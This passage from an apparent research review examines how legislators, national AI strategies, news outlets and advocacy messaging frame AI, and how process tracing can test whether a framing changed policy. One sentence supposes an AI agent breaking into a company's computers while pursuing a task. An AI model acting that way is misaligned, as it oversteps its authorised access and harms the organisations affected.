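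| Proposed response | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Encouraging adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting AI | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating people who lose out | 2.3% |

The lead coder checked 538 speeches and agreed with the model 97.8 percent of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. On 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, a second coder agreed with the model 85.8 percent of the time. The model did not receive the speaker's party, which is a good precaution, although the words of a speech sometimes reveal the party.

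Parties differed mainly in whether they saw AI as a threat. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left called AI a threat to work. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of theirs, while social democrats mentioned both about equally. The radical right's optimism is surprising, because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

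Speakers who called AI a threat mostly proposed regulation, and those who called it an opportunity mostly proposed investment. This could be because describing a problem a certain way makes some remedies seem natural, or because a party that already wants regulation looks for a threat to justify it.

The United States was among the countries whose speeches leaned most towards opportunity, although most Americans want more regulation. This gives some support to the suggestion that legislators and voters see AI differently. But the speeches were about work, and a member of Congress who expects AI to create jobs could still vote for a safety-testing law.

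National strategies are more uniform. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, hand-coded 74 strategies in English published between 2017 and 2025. Seventy-one supported AI research, 68 endorsed ethical use and 59 aimed to make the country a leader in AI. Only 23 had human rights as a goal and 15 had national security, though many governments deal with security in separate documents.

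These figures count a passing mention the same as a whole chapter. A strategy with 40 pages on economic growth and one paragraph on ethics would count once under each, so the figures cannot show which it stresses. The study's description of its methods also gives no score for agreement between coders. A wish to lead in AI does not by itself amount to race framing.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared coverage by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. The study used two language models to identify the moral of each story in 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautious moral than AI articles from the other regions.

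But North American news was more negative in general. About 33 percent of its AI articles were negative, compared with 41 percent of its articles on other subjects. Once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in caution fell to 5.0 points. An article can be negative because it warns about AI, however, so adjusting for tone may also remove some of the caution. The true difference attributable to AI could be larger than 5 points.

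The harms that American readers hear about also depend on the outlet. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 31,252 articles from six countries. Right-leaning American outlets most often covered malicious people misusing AI, while left-leaning ones most often covered AI's social, economic and environmental harms. Someone who reads only about malicious misuse may think first of punishing users rather than regulating developers. The researchers could not download many paywalled articles, so the sample may not represent what subscribers read.

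### Testing a description on the public

Finding a framing in a text does not show that it affects readers, who have ideas of their own. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) starts from those ideas. It comes from the FrameWorks Institute, which advises advocates on communication and wanted people to see that AI can reproduce social injustice. The institute found that many people thought of AI as objective, as a consumer product, or as something opposed to humanity. They tended to blame any harm on individual "bad actors".

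The FrameWorks Institute then ran three online experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Some read a short message about AI, and a control group went straight to the questions. Explaining that AI depends on data made people less likely to think AI is unbiased. Explaining how society produces the data helped them see how biased AI could harm poor people and people of colour. In one of the institute's examples, police arrest more people in neighbourhoods they patrol heavily, so an AI system trained on arrest records sends even more police there. When the message mentioned who holds power, comparing AI to an "echo" of society's biases also helped people see that it could cause harm.

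The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it is not conscious. In interviews and focus groups, this seemed to reassure some people who had feared an AI takeover. The institute considers that progress because people can then think about harms they can control. But an AI agent does not need to be conscious to break into a company's computers while pursuing a task, so the definition may reassure people about losing control for a reason that has little to do with the risk.

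Examples of injustice also moved the focus groups' conversation from existential threats to preventing harm. But Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. The two findings may not conflict, since the focus groups had only 36 members and no comparison group. A randomised experiment could test whether attention moves more easily from existential threats to present harms than the other way round.

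The experiments are also old for research on AI. The last one ended about four months after the release of ChatGPT, when few people had much experience with chatbots. Most of the survey results in the brief are about understanding, not support for a policy. The evidence about regulation comes mainly from interviews, in which people suggested regulation along with other remedies, such as better training for programmers.

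### Cause or justification

Suppose a senator votes against a safety-testing law and says the law would help China. The framing of AI as a race with China may have persuaded her. Or she may have decided earlier, because a large employer in her state opposed the law, and then chosen China as a more respectable reason. She could give the same speech in either case, so the speech alone doesn't show whether the framing influenced her vote.

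Political scientists use process tracing to decide between such explanations. They work out the steps by which each explanation would have led to the decision, then look for evidence that is likely under one and unlikely under the other. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that the senator was persuaded and that she was only justifying her vote. The chance that she would mention China in a speech is 90 percent if she was persuaded and 80 percent if she was only justifying her vote. If she does mention it, the probability that she was persuaded rises only from 50 to 53 percent (0.9/1.7).

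Suppose the researcher then finds a private note in which the senator says she had planned to support the law but changed her mind because of China. The chance of finding such a note might be 30 percent if she was persuaded, but only 3 percent if she was not. Finding it would raise the probability that she was persuaded to about 92 percent. Searching and finding no note would lower the probability only to 45 percent, because most people never write down why they changed their minds.

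Four kinds of evidence are especially useful:

- **Timing.** The framing has to reach the senator before she decides. If it does, it could still be a justification, because lobbyists often supply arguments before a vote.
- **Private records.** Emails, drafts and minutes can show whether she talks about China when no voter is listening. If she talks only about the employer, persuasion looks much less likely.
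- **A decision against interest.** If the employer supported the law and she voted against it anyway, its influence could not explain her vote.
- **Similar cases with different framings.** Two states with similar industries and politics might consider the same bill, one as child protection and the other as protection against extinction. A difference in the result would suggest that the framing mattered, though campaigners may have chosen each framing because they expected it to work there.

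Studies of AI policy can rarely show more than that a framing reached policymakers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already "materializing in policy decisions". They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase about extinction from the Center for AI Safety's statement in a September 2023 speech, so the phrase had clearly reached her. But the Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement, so the statement cannot explain why the EU decided to regulate AI. It could at most have influenced later changes.

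Bareis and colleagues have a better example in SB 1047, the California testing bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The Center had also issued the warning, so the link does not depend on similar wording. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so this is evidence that the framing influenced a proposal, not that it changed the law. Bareis and colleagues also mention the ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President Vance. Those ties are poor evidence that extinction warnings guide policy, since Thiel and Andreessen both argue against slowing AI down.

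In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that participants used stories about AI and progress to support some rules and make others seem infeasible or even anti-American. The testimony is good evidence of what senators heard, but senators help choose their witnesses and may invite people who agree with them. To show that the testimony changed anything, a researcher would need to know the senators' positions beforehand and compare successive drafts of their bills.

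Abiri's claim that arms-race framing "has fostered" deregulation has a similar weakness, because many politicians who talk about the race already disliked regulation.

In their parliamentary study, Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, even after accounting for ideology, country and year. They do not claim that being in government caused the difference. Researchers could test whether it did by following the same parties through a change of government. If a party warned about AI in opposition and praised it soon after taking office, the move into government would probably explain the change in framing.

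None of these studies uses private records to show that a framing changed a decision. Such records may eventually become public through court cases or freedom-of-information requests. One example from the pre-emption fight is the White House's letter opposing Utah's safety bill, which is evidence of political pressure but not that anyone found the argument convincing.

A framing used as a justification can also change how a legislator votes, even if it doesn't change her mind. A senator who wants to help an AI company may not dare to do so unless she can give voters a respectable reason, such as competition with China. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing laws that companies oppose equally strongly but that differ in how easily an opponent can connect them with China. Limits on children's chatbots would be a good comparison, because it is hard to argue that they would make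 the United States lose the AI race. In his order against state AI laws, President Trump told officials to leave child-safety rules alone, as this explanation would predict, though he may have spared them simply because they are popular.
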